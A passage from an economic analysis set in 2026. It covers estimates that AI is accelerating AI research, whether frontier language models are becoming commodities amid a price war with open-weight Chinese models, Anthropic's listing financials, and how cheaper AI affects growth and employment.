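Six weeks later METR put the pace at about twice the earlier rate. The two findings are closer than they look. The September document estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to thezvi, and the document for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7, as Infobae reports. METR got 1.9 by adding unreleased models, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which includes a threshold of 2. If AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, as METR guesses, AI alone accounts for a speed-up of only about 1.7 times.

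METR nevertheless thinks Anthropic was slow to recognise the change. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), its staff say it is plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though they agree that those models posed a low risk of catastrophe. They also concluded that Anthropic's public August report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

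Anthropic's position has also changed. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the company wrote in its stock-market listing documents that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. To meet the threshold, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI must plausibly be the cause. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, believes Anthropic has already crossed it. The company has promised its own analysis.

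METR warns that progress may have been unusually slow in its baseline period, 2023 to 2025, which would make the recent pace look more impressive than it is. METR's index also covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI may be improving fastest.

In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), Ramez Naam sees no improvement in OpenAI's results on real research tasks, the work that matters most. If models keep gaining ECI points without getting better at such tasks, e should be small. But a test of what a model can do alone could miss much of the help it gives human researchers.

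Even a confirmed doubling would not settle whether the loop is strong enough. In Cunningham and colleagues' formula, if the loop's strength, L, stays constant and below 1, feedback eventually raises the pace of progress to 1/(1 − L) times what it would otherwise be. The formula implies that a loop of 0.5 would double the pace and then add nothing more, and that their central figure of 0.56 would raise it about 2.3-fold. The doubling that METR found is therefore about what one would expect from a loop too weak to sustain acceleration.

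The same pattern would also appear early on if the feedback loop were above 1. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year "if acceleration compounds". If the loop were weaker, the pace would level off at around double, provided that the numbers of people and chips kept growing as before.

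## The case that AI models become a commodity

The case for commodification is that several developers will sell very similar models, which cost a lot to train and little to run. Competition would then push prices down towards the cost of running the models. Even if a feedback loop doubled the pace of AI progress, that would not determine who profits from the better models.

### Why training costs don't hold the price up

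Suppose companies A and B each spend $1 billion training a model. The models are equally good, and each costs $1 per million tokens to run (tokens are the word fragments developers bill by). Customers want 1,000 trillion tokens in total. They buy from the cheaper company, or half from each if prices are equal.

| A's price | B's price | A's income after running costs | B's income after running costs |
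|---|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | $3.00 | $1.0 billion | $1.0 billion |
| $2.90 | $3.00 | $1.9 billion | 0 |
| $2.90 | $2.80 | 0 | $1.8 billion |
| $1.00 | $1.00 | 0 | 0 |

At $3, both companies would just recover their training costs. But A can nearly double its income by charging ten cents less, and B must then cut its own price or sell nothing. The cuts continue until the price reaches $1, because the training money is already spent and any sale above $1 is better than no sale. Each company then loses $1 billion. Economists call this Bertrand competition, after the French mathematician who described it in 1883.

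A company that expected this wouldn't train a second model, and the first would have no rival. So in the example, prices stay low only if somebody keeps supplying rival models without needing to earn back the full cost of training them. Open-weight models make this possible, because companies can host them and sell the answers without having paid for the training.

Prices can stay above $1 if chips are scarce, since A can't take B's customers without the chips to serve them. A can also charge more if its model is better. If customers think A's model is worth $2 more per million tokens than B's, A can charge almost $3 while B charges $1.

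### What makes models interchangeable

Real models are not identical, but developers can copy one another quickly. They use variations on the same published designs, and Roth argues in *AGI Won't Come. Then What?* that they can't protect these designs with patents the way a drug company protects a molecule. They can also train a new model on the answers of a rival's model.

Copying of this kind may have limits. When British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, it was far behind the leading American models at offensive cyber tasks. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the gap. A model trained on another model's answers might miss skills that those answers rarely demonstrate.

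Two models can be interchangeable for a particular job even if one is better at other things. The start-up Lindy sells an AI assistant that manages inboxes and calendars. It tested a model from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer of open-weight models, and found that the model did this work as well as Anthropic's mid-range Sonnet for a tenth of the price, according to Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Here, Piling Pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic*. Lindy still uses a more advanced Anthropic model for its own programming.

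*Routing* software automatically sends each request to the cheapest model that can handle it. Executives who use such tools said they had cut the cost of some tasks by as much as 95%. Another start-up, Detail, which finds bugs in software, moved 90% of its work from Claude and Google's Gemini to custom models and GLM, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Z.ai.

Switching models often takes little effort. Vercel passes requests from business software to AI developers, and its customers can change models by editing one line of code. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that three in five of the teams with substantial use in both June and July had changed at least a quarter of their mix of models. It is harder to find out whether a cheaper model is good enough, and Lindy had to build a lot of software to do that.

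### How far behind the open models are

If open-weight models were as good as closed ones, few customers would pay extra for a closed one. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 Epoch had put the lag at around three months, so open models had stayed close behind closed ones but had not caught up.

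The lag varies by skill. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can break into computer systems. Its July paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap was six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI says its result can't support conclusions about other capabilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a cyber lag of six to seven months in October 2026, and a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture.

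The lag also depends on how one measures it. In June, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, the same as an OpenAI model from 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model by then scored 60, as *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) notes. A buyer who needed the best model would have found GLM-5.2 a poor substitute, even though it was only a few months behind by the first measure.

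The shorter a developer's lead, the more it must charge. Suppose A's model is the best for four months and A sells 500 trillion tokens in that time. To recover $1 billion, A has to charge $3 per million tokens, which is $2 above its running cost. If the lead lasts only two months and A sells at the same rate, it has to charge $5.

Customers may refuse to pay much more for better performance. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* draws on spending by American businesses that use Ramp's corporate payment tools. It concludes that Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached the limit of what they would pay, because it cost about twice as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the extra performance wasn't worth the difference. On Vercel, however, Fable 5 quickly grew to 13% of all customer spending in July.

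### The price of a fixed level of capability

Epoch AI measured how fast the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell up to early 2025. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. By December 2024, Phi 4, a small model, got a higher score on a set of PhD-level science questions for 12 cents per million tokens. Across all the models it compared, Epoch found that the price of GPT-4's performance on those questions fell 40-fold a year. For other tests and levels of performance, the rate ranged from ninefold to 900-fold a year. The fastest falls were the most recent, so Epoch was unsure whether they would last.

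Other estimates are closer to the bottom of that range. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at five- to tenfold a year. Lazarevič, in *AI měla zdražit. Místo toho začíná cenová válka*, reports a newer Epoch estimate of a 47% fall each quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year.

Prices within a class of model fall more slowly, presumably because the models in each class keep getting better. *Tiered Super-Moore’s Law* (Du, 2026) found that prices halved every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones.

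These figures don't prove that AI is becoming a commodity. A company without rivals might also lower its prices as its costs fell, to sell more. Hardware explains only a little of the decline. According to Epoch AI, the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown by about 49% a year since 2023. If the price of a fixed level of model performance fell 13-fold a year, better algorithms, smaller models and thinner profit margins must together account for almost a ninefold fall. Only the part that came from margins is a sign of commodification, and outsiders can't calculate it because developers don't publish their running costs.

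### The price war of 2026

Better evidence comes from how developers reacted to one another's prices. In June 2026, Fable 5 cost more than 50 times as much per token as DeepSeek's V4 Pro, and OpenAI was considering drastic price cuts. In July, Meta, SpaceX and Moonshot released cheaper competitors to the leading models within eight days (Big Technology, *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment*). On 22 September, OpenAI and Anthropic launched cheaper versions of their flagship models within hours of each other (Nolan 2026, *What AI slowdown?*). xAI had promoted its new Grok 4.7 on price the day before, and *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier* (Mills 2026) reports that much of its advantage was gone in 24 hours.

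The table gives list prices in dollars per million tokens, for input (what the customer sends) and output (what the model writes). Each later price is for a newer version of the model. Most of the prices come from Woolf's (2026) timeline in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, and the November price comes from HeadTopics' *アンソロピックのClaude価格引き下げやGoogle、OpenAIの新モデル投入などでAI界隈が活発化*.

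| Model line | Earlier price | Later price | Fall in input price |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Luna (small) | 1.00 / 6.00 (June) | 0.10 / 0.50 (September) | 90% |
| OpenAI's Sol | 5 / 30 (June) | 2 / 10 (September) | 60% |
| Anthropic's Opus | 5 / 25 (July) | 4 / 20 (September) | 20% |
| Anthropic's Fable | 10 / 50 (June) | 8 / 40 (November) | 20% |

The biggest cuts came at the cheap end, where open-weight models compete most directly. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% five weeks after announcing the model. Its running costs probably didn't fall that much in five weeks, so either the old price was well above cost or the new one was below it. Woolf points out that without the cut, DeepSeek's V4 Pro would have beaten Luna in OpenAI's own comparison of quality and cost. Anthropic, by contrast, said Opus 5.5 was cheaper because it needed less computing to run, a saving that a developer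 might pass on even without a price war.

By October, OpenAI's cheapest model had a lower input price than DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, which cost 15 cents according to Dong-Ilbo's *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026). Anthropic had sold nothing in the lowest price range in the summer, but it then released Claude Haiku 5.5 at 10 cents, according to 全 and 金's *再现“深度求索冲击”……高性价比中国模型份额超过美国三家公司总和* (2026). PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready* reports that the Chinese developer MiniMax claimed later that month to have cut costs by 70%.

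List prices don't reflect every price cut. A coding agent rereads the whole conversation at every step, and developers charge a lower "cache" rate for text the model has already processed. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, it left the input and output prices alone but cut the cache rate by 75%. Woolf estimates that this made the model 70% to 75% cheaper to use for coding. That would be right if cached text made up nearly all of the bill. Output tokens cost much more than cached ones, though, so if cached text made up nearly all of the tokens, the saving would be closer to half.

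### Who is switching

The venture capitalist Tunguz (2026), in *A Change in AI Strategy*, suggests that models may have just become commodities, citing a 41% fall in prices. That figure comes from Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, which found that the average price American businesses paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to 68 cents in September. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, told Fortune (2026) that the market was starting to price tokens more like a commodity. Tunguz also points to a fall in the frontier models' share of tokens, from 53% in August to about 45%. But Ramp adds that the share was still higher than at the start of July, so the fall could be a fluctuation.

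The average price can fall without any company changing its prices. On Vercel's gateway, it fell by 13.6% in July entirely because customers moved to cheaper models, some of them to models from the same developer. For example, OpenAI's average price per token fell by 42% because 85% of its additional volume went to its cheapest GPT-5 model.

On Vercel's gateway, which gives access to many companies' models, DeepSeek's share of tokens rose from under 1% in April to about a quarter in July, and the combined share of the main open-weight developers rose from 11% to 36%. On OpenRouter, a similar platform, Chinese models received about 48% of requests in early October, while models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together received 40.3%.

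These platforms attract customers who want to compare models, so their usage data overstates how far the wider market has moved. Only 6.4% of the AI-buying businesses in Ramp's data used open-source models, and Ramp thinks even that figure is too high because it counts every business that uses a routing platform. Ramp concludes that open-source models did not cause the fall in spending on frontier models. They could still have caused some of the price cuts. If OpenAI lowers its prices to stop customers leaving for DeepSeek, those customers pay less without switching.

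The tokens that moved to open-weight models were the cheapest. Open-weight models had 36% of Vercel's token volume in July but only 8.6% of spending, while Anthropic, whose models are much more expensive, had 65% of spending. However, the open-weight share of spending had more than doubled in a month. Nearly all of the increase went to Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, which customers were using for the long, complex tasks that closed models had dominated.

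### Why Chinese developers might want cheap models

The theory depends on somebody paying to train rival models that may never earn the money back. Chinese companies have made most of the leading open-weight models, and Roth argues that China is turning AI into a commodity on purpose. By his figures, big American technology companies will invest $764 billion in AI infrastructure in 2026, against $102 billion for their Chinese counterparts. American companies need high prices to justify that spending. If Chinese companies can match each capability 6 to 18 months later and charge only the cost of running the models, American companies will not be able to keep prices high. Competition in AI would then depend on chips and electricity, and Roth thinks China would win because it is a manufacturing power.

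He shows how China might benefit but gives no evidence that anyone planned it, such as a policy document or a statement by one of the companies. Some of his numbers also make the followers look better than they should. For example, DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost excludes hardware and research, as he says in a footnote. He also claims that no Western company can match Chinese prices and still recover its training costs. That is harder to judge now that OpenAI's Luna has a lower input price than DeepSeek, because OpenAI hasn't shown whether Luna covers its costs.

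Low prices and open weights have more ordinary explanations. A little-known company may have to charge less to win customers. Open weights make a Chinese company's models easier to adopt abroad, because a European company, for example, can run them on its own servers without sending its customers' data to China. Alibaba also rents out computing power, and cheap models give people more reason to rent it.

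Not all the companies seem to want to destroy margins, either. Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2 cost more than 11 times as much per token as DeepSeek's models on Vercel's gateway. Their makers seem to be charging more as their models improve, much as American developers do. Roth himself expects Chinese companies to stop publishing their weights if they can still make money at the frontier.

If they did, others would have reasons to take their place. Nvidia sells chips, so it gains when models are cheap and people use more of them. It has released its own family of open models and invested in Reflection, an American start-up that launched an open model in October. The investor Gavin Baker welcomed the price war, arguing that lower margins on models are good for companies that sell power, chips, cloud computing and software.

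### How the pace of progress changes the market

A stall in frontier progress would favour commodification most. If followers kept up their present pace, the best open-weight models would catch up within about four months on Epoch's measure. Roth calls this the world with "close to no headroom", in which the advantage goes to whoever spent least to reach that level. But if a chip shortage caused the stall, it would slow the followers as well, and might keep prices high even if the models were identical. Developers might also stop training open models once investors lost interest, though the existing ones would remain available.

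Self-sustaining acceleration would make AI models less like commodities. If progress became twice as fast and followers still needed four months to catch up, the gap would grow from 8 ECI points to 16, and a cheap model would be a worse substitute for the best one. Followers might shorten the delay by using the leaders' models in their own research, if the leaders sold those models.

If humans kept setting the pace of AI progress, the newest models would probably sell at a high price for a few months, until open-weight models could do the same work and the price collapsed. Something similar happened to GPT-4, though over a longer period. The leading developers could keep earning a premium, but only by developing one expensive model after another.

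Their earnings would then depend on how much work needed the newest model. Lindy has moved its email work to DeepSeek but still uses Anthropic for programming. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can already do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic rich. A company like Lindy could soon move its programming too, unless by then it wants its agents to write software that requires a newer model.

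## The case that the leading developers keep their pricing power

Prices can fall a long way and still stay well above the cost of supply. People who expect the leading developers to keep their pricing power think this will happen for the most valuable work, even if AI progress never becomes self-sustaining and no company gets too far ahead to catch.

### How many developers the market can pay for

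Suppose developers together earn $40 billion a year beyond the cost of running their models, and each must spend $5 billion a year to keep its model at the frontier. Eight developers of equal size can break even. If staying at the frontier costs each developer $20 billion, only two can. A market that one company can serve more cheaply than several is called a *natural monopoly*. The market for the most capable models tends towards one, according to Vipra and Korinek's *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023).

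If the market also quadruples, there is room for eight developers again. But the leaders might spend their extra income on better models, which would raise the cost of keeping up. In that case the market could grow enormously and still support only two or three companies.

So far the number of serious competitors has been rising. In July 2026 Big Technology wrote that there might eventually be six or more frontier developers instead of two or three. That doesn't prove the market can support six, because some, such as Meta, can pay for their models with money from their other businesses.

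Customer data might help the leaders too. A popular model produces more data about what users want, which its developer can use to improve the model and attract more users. In a theoretical model, *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) finds that this loop, once strong enough, pushes the industry towards natural monopoly. The paper argues that competition was easier when developers trained on fixed public datasets, and that training on human feedback and synthetic data favours whoever is ahead. But the best open-weight models were only about four months behind the leaders in 2026, so the loop doesn't seem to have shut out followers yet.

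Governments could reduce competition by restricting foreign or open-weight models. A ban on Chinese models would remove much of the pressure that made OpenAI and Anthropic cut the prices of their smallest models. But American developers would still compete with one another, and companies that had already downloaded a model's weights could keep running it unless the ban also covered its use.

### When a small difference in quality is worth paying for

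On a long task, small differences in reliability lead to large differences in the success rate. Suppose a task has 50 steps and a mistake in any of them ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will succeed in about 61% of its attempts, compared with about 22% for a model that gets each step right 97% of the time.

If the user keeps trying until an attempt succeeds, the average cost is:

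cost per completed task = (m + h) / q

Here m is the price of running the model once, h is the cost of checking the result, and q is the chance of success. The table compares a cheap model with one that costs 50 times as much per attempt.

| | Cheap model | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Price of one attempt | $0.10 | $5.00 |
| Chance of success | 22% | 61% |
| Cost per completed task if checking is free | about $0.50 | about $8 |
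| Cost per completed task if checking takes $10 of a person's time | about $46 | about $25 |

The cheap model is much the better buy if software can check the work, but the expensive model is the better buy if a person has to check it. The formula also assumes that each attempt has an independent chance of success, but a cheap model that can't do one of the steps will keep failing.

Anthropic makes a similar argument. According to Hindustan Times, a spokesman said that companies increasingly compare the price of a finished task instead of the price per token, and that a better model sometimes needs fewer tokens.

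The saving in tokens can be far too small to matter. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) priced runs by AI agents that work with data. At list prices in October 2026, a basic run cost $8.46 per task with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 5.5 cents with GLM, a gap of more than 150-fold. But those costs are per attempt, whether or not the answer was right, and some of the cheaper models cost less partly because they did less of the work. Models that investigated thoroughly cost an average of $1.97 per task, while those that answered too early or stopped too soon cost 15 to 18 cents.

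*The Price of Progress* compares the cost of running whole benchmarks, which accounts for differences in how many tokens models use. The cost of achieving a given score falls five- to tenfold each year, but the cost of running the leading models on the same tests has risen three- to 18-fold a year, because they are bigger and reason for longer. A customer who spends $100 now might therefore pay $10 to $20 next year if their needs stay the same, but $300 to $1,800 if they always want the best model. On a test of PhD-level science questions in November 2025, open-weight models were often the best value at low and middling prices, but closed models mostly had the lowest error rates.

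The same study tried to measure how much competition contributed to the fall in prices. Anyone can host an open-weight model, so its price should stay fairly close to the cost of running it. If closed models had been losing their profit margins, their prices should have fallen faster than those of open ones. They fell only slightly faster, and better algorithms explained much more of the decline. The data end in November 2025, before the price war.

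In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) combined posted prices with a capability score estimated from benchmarks. At constant capability, the price per token fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, though the true rate could be anywhere from 10% to 59%. Developers hardly changed the prices of models already on sale, so the decline came from new models that were better but cost about the same. This price did not fall in the first seven months of 2026.

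Zhu could not tell whether the price of completed tasks had risen or fallen. One method gives an estimated rise of 36% a year from April 2025, and another gives an estimated fall of 38% a year from March 2026, but both estimates are also consistent with no change. The main problem is that Zhu had token counts from only a single measurement, in the summer of 2026, and had to apply them to all the earlier months. Zhu has withdrawn a result for completed tasks that appeared in an earlier version of the paper.

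In Zhu's data, a model one standard deviation more capable than another cost about 3.5 times as much in early 2025 but 1.9 times as much by July 2026, which suggests that the leaders were losing pricing power. But if we leave out six benchmarks whose questions some models may have seen in training, the ratio rises over the same period, from 1.3 to 1.6. We therefore can't be sure whether customers were already becoming less willing to pay for quality before the price cuts of September.

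### How easily customers can leave

A customer can replace a model by changing a line of code, but a product that hundreds of employees use every day is harder to replace. A year before the price war, Anthropic mostly sold direct access to its models. By mid-2026, a much larger share of its business came from its own products, especially Claude Code. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, argues that companies have built Claude Code so deeply into their systems for testing and releasing software that a better model from a rival would not displace it. PitchBook thinks these switching costs last, while half of any lead on benchmarks disappears within six to 12 months.

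Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that by September 2026 more than 11,900 Anthropic customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year. The company's *net revenue retention* was about 900%, which normally means that customers from a year earlier were spending nine times as much. But this could happen without any lock-in, because those customers could be increasing their spending elsewhere even faster.

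Data from routing platforms suggest that many customers use several suppliers. OpenRouter said that more than 500 organisations had swapped closed models for open ones. Among its biggest spenders, use of open models grew four times as fast as use of closed ones between autumn 2025 and spring 2026. But these platforms attract the customers keenest to switch.

Demirer and colleagues (2025), whose work Zhu summarises, studied demand using data from both OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud service. They found wide price differences between models of comparable capability. If buyers saw these models as interchangeable, they would all choose the cheaper ones. Buyers who pay more might be locked in, but they might also care about speed or privacy, or not have tested the alternatives.

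A better test would be what customers do when their supplier falls behind. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter of 2026 but only 47% in the third. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), attributes the slowdown partly to a "rough patch" in the quality of Anthropic's models compared with OpenAI's. If he is right, customers care a great deal about having the best model, as the argument for pricing power requires. But they also react within months when another company offers a better one, so a developer can't rely on lock-in for long.

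### What Anthropic's accounts show

The figures below come from the listing documents Anthropic had to publish to sell shares to the public in November 2026. The third-quarter results are unaudited, and that quarter's revenue per dollar of computing is calculated from the other figures.

| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
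| Computing costs as a share of revenue | 48% | 58% |
| Revenue per dollar of computing | $2.08 | about $1.72 |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

The adjusted margin leaves out share-based pay and charges for a donation-matching programme. Those charges came to $2 billion in the third quarter, more than the operating loss.

The documents don't list the cost of answering customers' requests separately. But even if all of Anthropic's spending on computing had gone to answering them, customers would have paid about 1.7 times that cost. The true ratio would be higher if any of the spending went to training and research. On average, then, Anthropic was still charging well above marginal cost.

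This is good evidence that frontier AI was not yet a commodity, but it doesn't show that selling it is very profitable. A developer needs a large markup just to pay for the next model. In the last quarter of 2025, Anthropic's revenue didn't cover its computing costs, as Tully (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*.

Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. Without them, third-quarter revenue would have been about 3.5% higher, assuming the same usage. That is a small loss for a price war, but Anthropic cut the price of Opus only eight days before the quarter ended, so the figure includes little of that cut's effect.

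The early signs for the following quarter were good. Anthropic's *run rate*, its current revenue scaled up to a full year, rose from $71 billion at the end of September to $81 billion at the end of October, according to company figures in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. Before the listing documents came out, Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) had reported a run rate of $9 billion at the end of 2025 and $47 billion in late May.

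Lower prices may even have helped the leading developers. Mills reports that the investment firm Citadel Securities found that cheaper tokens were leading customers to use more of them and that total spending on AI was rising. However, if a developer halves its price and sells three times as many tokens, its revenue rises by half while its running costs triple. Its profit rises only if the original price per token was more than four times the running cost per token.

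We know much less about OpenAI, which has not listed its shares. Leaked accounts that the Financial Times verified show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The two companies' revenues are hard to compare directly. Futurum Group says Anthropic counts its sales before subtracting what its partners keep, which makes its revenue look larger than that of companies that subtract it first.

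Investors seem to expect high profits. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion* reports that they paid $83 a share, above the $70 to $78 the company first proposed, valuing it at about $1.5 trillion. But they may be betting on a future in which AI does improve itself. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's core plan is to achieve recursive self-improvement, and it told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it did not.

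### Who gains from scarce chips

A shortage of chips lets developers ration their models and charge more, but it also lets chip owners charge developers more. Anthropic blamed its third-quarter loss mainly on the donation charges and on $5 billion of computing it had bought at short notice, at much higher prices than under its long-term contracts. A shortage therefore helps a developer most if it has already secured cheap computing. OpenAI thought it had this advantage when the price war began.

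Long contracts are risky if the shortage ends. Anthropic has committed to spending $900.9 billion, nearly all of it on computing, including $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). To keep that $70.7 billion at 58% of revenue, it would need revenue of about $122 billion that year, 50% more than its October run rate.

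Anthropic would also have a strong reason to cut prices if demand fell short of expectations. Tully found that it cannot cancel 70%, by value, of the main computing deals in its first filing. A company that must pay for chips whether or not it uses them is better off selling answers cheaply than leaving the chips idle. In Periodista Digital's *Anthropic se prepara para salir a bolsa tras crecer un 1200 %* (2026), the broker Pedro Santa Cruz compares Anthropic's position to that of American railways in the 19th century, which had borrowed at fixed rates while prices were falling. After the panic of 1893, a quarter of the country's track went into receivership.

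### A cheap tier and an expensive frontier

The evidence for cheap models is consistent with the evidence for pricing power if the market has two tiers. Customers send routine work to whichever model is cheapest and pay more for the newest models when a task is difficult or mistakes are costly. Routing software already does this, and some agents switch models partway through a job. Andrew Moore, who used to run Google's cloud AI business, told the Wall Street Journal that his start-up's agents do as much as they can with the cheapest models and switch temporarily to a better one when they run into difficulty.

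In such a market, frontier developers can earn most of the money while handling little of the work. If a company sends 90% of its tokens to a cheap model and 10% to one that costs 50 times as much, the expensive model accounts for about 85% of the bill. If that model's share of tokens then drops to 5%, the frontier developer loses half its income from that customer, even though 95% of the tokens still go to the same model as before. A developer's income can therefore be much less secure than its share of use suggests.

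If cheap open-weight models took over long coding jobs and other difficult work soon after each new closed model appeared, the leading developers would have less and less time to recover their training costs. Santa Cruz suggests watching Anthropic's accounts as cheaper long-term computing replaces expensive short-term computing. If computing costs don't then fall as a share of revenue, price cuts are probably using up the savings.

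The leading developers could also take over the cheap tier. OpenAI and Anthropic already sell small models at prices close to those of the Chinese developers. They could put them inside their own products and charge for a finished piece of work, without letting the customer choose which model did it. A developer might then earn a high margin on, say, an audited set of accounts even if tokens were almost free. This would last only if customers kept paying the high price when a rival could produce equally good accounts with a cheap open-weight model.

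## Growth and jobs when AI is a cheap input

Even if tokens became almost free, the economy would not grow in proportion to the fall in their price. The gain depends on how much of the economy's work AI can do, and on whether the people who used to do that work find other useful work.

### What a cheaper input is worth

Economists estimate the gain from a cheaper input by multiplying its share of total costs by the fall in the natural logarithm of its price. Suppose an input accounts for 1% of costs and its price falls by 90%. The logarithm falls by about 2.3, and multiplying that by 1% means the economy can produce about 2.3% more with the same resources.

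A firm that kept buying the same amount of the input would cut its costs by only 0.9%. The rest of the 2.3% gain comes from new uses for the cheap input. To get the full gain, firms would have to buy ten times as much, so that the input still makes up 1% of their costs.

Spending on AI models is still small relative to GDP. Anthropic's annualized revenue of $81 billion in October equals about a quarter of 1% of American GDP. Another 90% price fall on an input of that size would add about 0.6% to output.

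But this leaves out the main thing AI could do, which is to replace work that people do now. Suppose a firm pays a translator $100 for a document, and a model can do the job equally well for $1. The firm saves $99. If competition between developers then cuts the model's price to 10 cents, the firm saves another 90 cents. For total output, it therefore matters more which tasks AI can do than whether it does them for $1 or for 10 cents. Pricing power would do more harm if a developer could charge $60, because many documents would then not be worth translating. (When a price cut comes out of a developer's profits, the customer's saving is the developer's loss, and the economy gains only from the extra use.)

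### When the rest of the work gets in the way

The rule breaks down when an input becomes almost free, because the logarithm of its price then falls without limit. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but its owner isn't 100 million times as productive, because somebody still has to decide what to compute.

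Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, work out how much such bottlenecks reduce the gain. Let s be the share of GDP that now pays for the tasks AI makes free. As in Tadepalli's formula, σ is the ease with which one task can make up for another (the *elasticity of substitution*), and tasks are complements when it is below 1. Then:

new output / old output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

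When σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1 and output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s). The table applies the formula to three shares.

| Share of GDP that becomes free (s) | Gain if σ = 0.3 | Gain if σ = 0.5 | Gain if σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (roughly the share of software) | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| One third (half of all pay) | 19% | 50% | 238% |
| 40% | 24% | 67% | 363% |

Unlimited free software would therefore make Americans only about 2% richer at a σ of 0.5. At a σ of 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, even making a third of the economy free would raise output by less than a fifth.

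The results depend heavily on σ, and economists disagree about its value. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) use 0.5 but note that estimates range from below 1 to above it. If σ is 1 or more, the formula's bottleneck disappears, and making a single task infinitely productive would make output infinite. Jones and Tonetti think this absurd result is a good reason to assume a value below 1. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) argues that economists' forecasts differ from AI researchers' largely because economists believe in such bottlenecks.

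The formula also assumes that nothing else changes, so people whose tasks become free do no other work. If they could all move to the remaining tasks and do them as well as anybody, the gain from making a third of the economy free would rise from 19% to about 78% at a σ of 0.3. That is an upper limit, because an accountant can't quickly become an electrician and some of the remaining work needs more machines as well as more people. Still, most of the possible gain depends on finding other work for the people AI replaces.

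Jones and Tonetti also estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, the country would have lost at least 87% of its growth in total factor productivity up to 2023, even though machines would have kept getting better at the old tasks. Something similar could happen if AI stalls but keeps getting cheaper. Prices would keep falling for the tasks AI already does, but the larger gains from reaching new tasks would stop. The 87% figure is shaky because it relies on ChatGPT's estimates of how many tasks firms automated each year, which Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement". If firms automated tasks at half the estimated rate, machines improved only 0.1 percentage points a year faster than people, instead of 3.6.

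Bottlenecks can benefit the people who work in them. When machines improve at their part of a job and people's part stays the same, people become the scarce input. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) shows that more productive machines would then raise labour's share of income. It also finds that if AI becomes a good enough substitute for labour in general, growth could continue just by adding more machines, and labour's share could fall towards zero.

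Radiology is an example of the first case. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more of them, and they earn more. Jones explains in slides for a May 2026 talk that radiologists do more than read scans, so automating 75% of a job's tasks can raise pay for the remaining tasks. He expects pay to fall when AI takes over the whole job, as self-driving cars could do with Uber driving.

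### The range of estimates

The best-known low estimate, published by the economist Daron Acemoglu in 2024, is that AI would raise American total factor productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. He used a version of the cost-share rule called Hulten's theorem, multiplying the share of work that AI will affect by the average saving on that work. For example, a 13% saving on 5% of the economy's costs would give about the same result.

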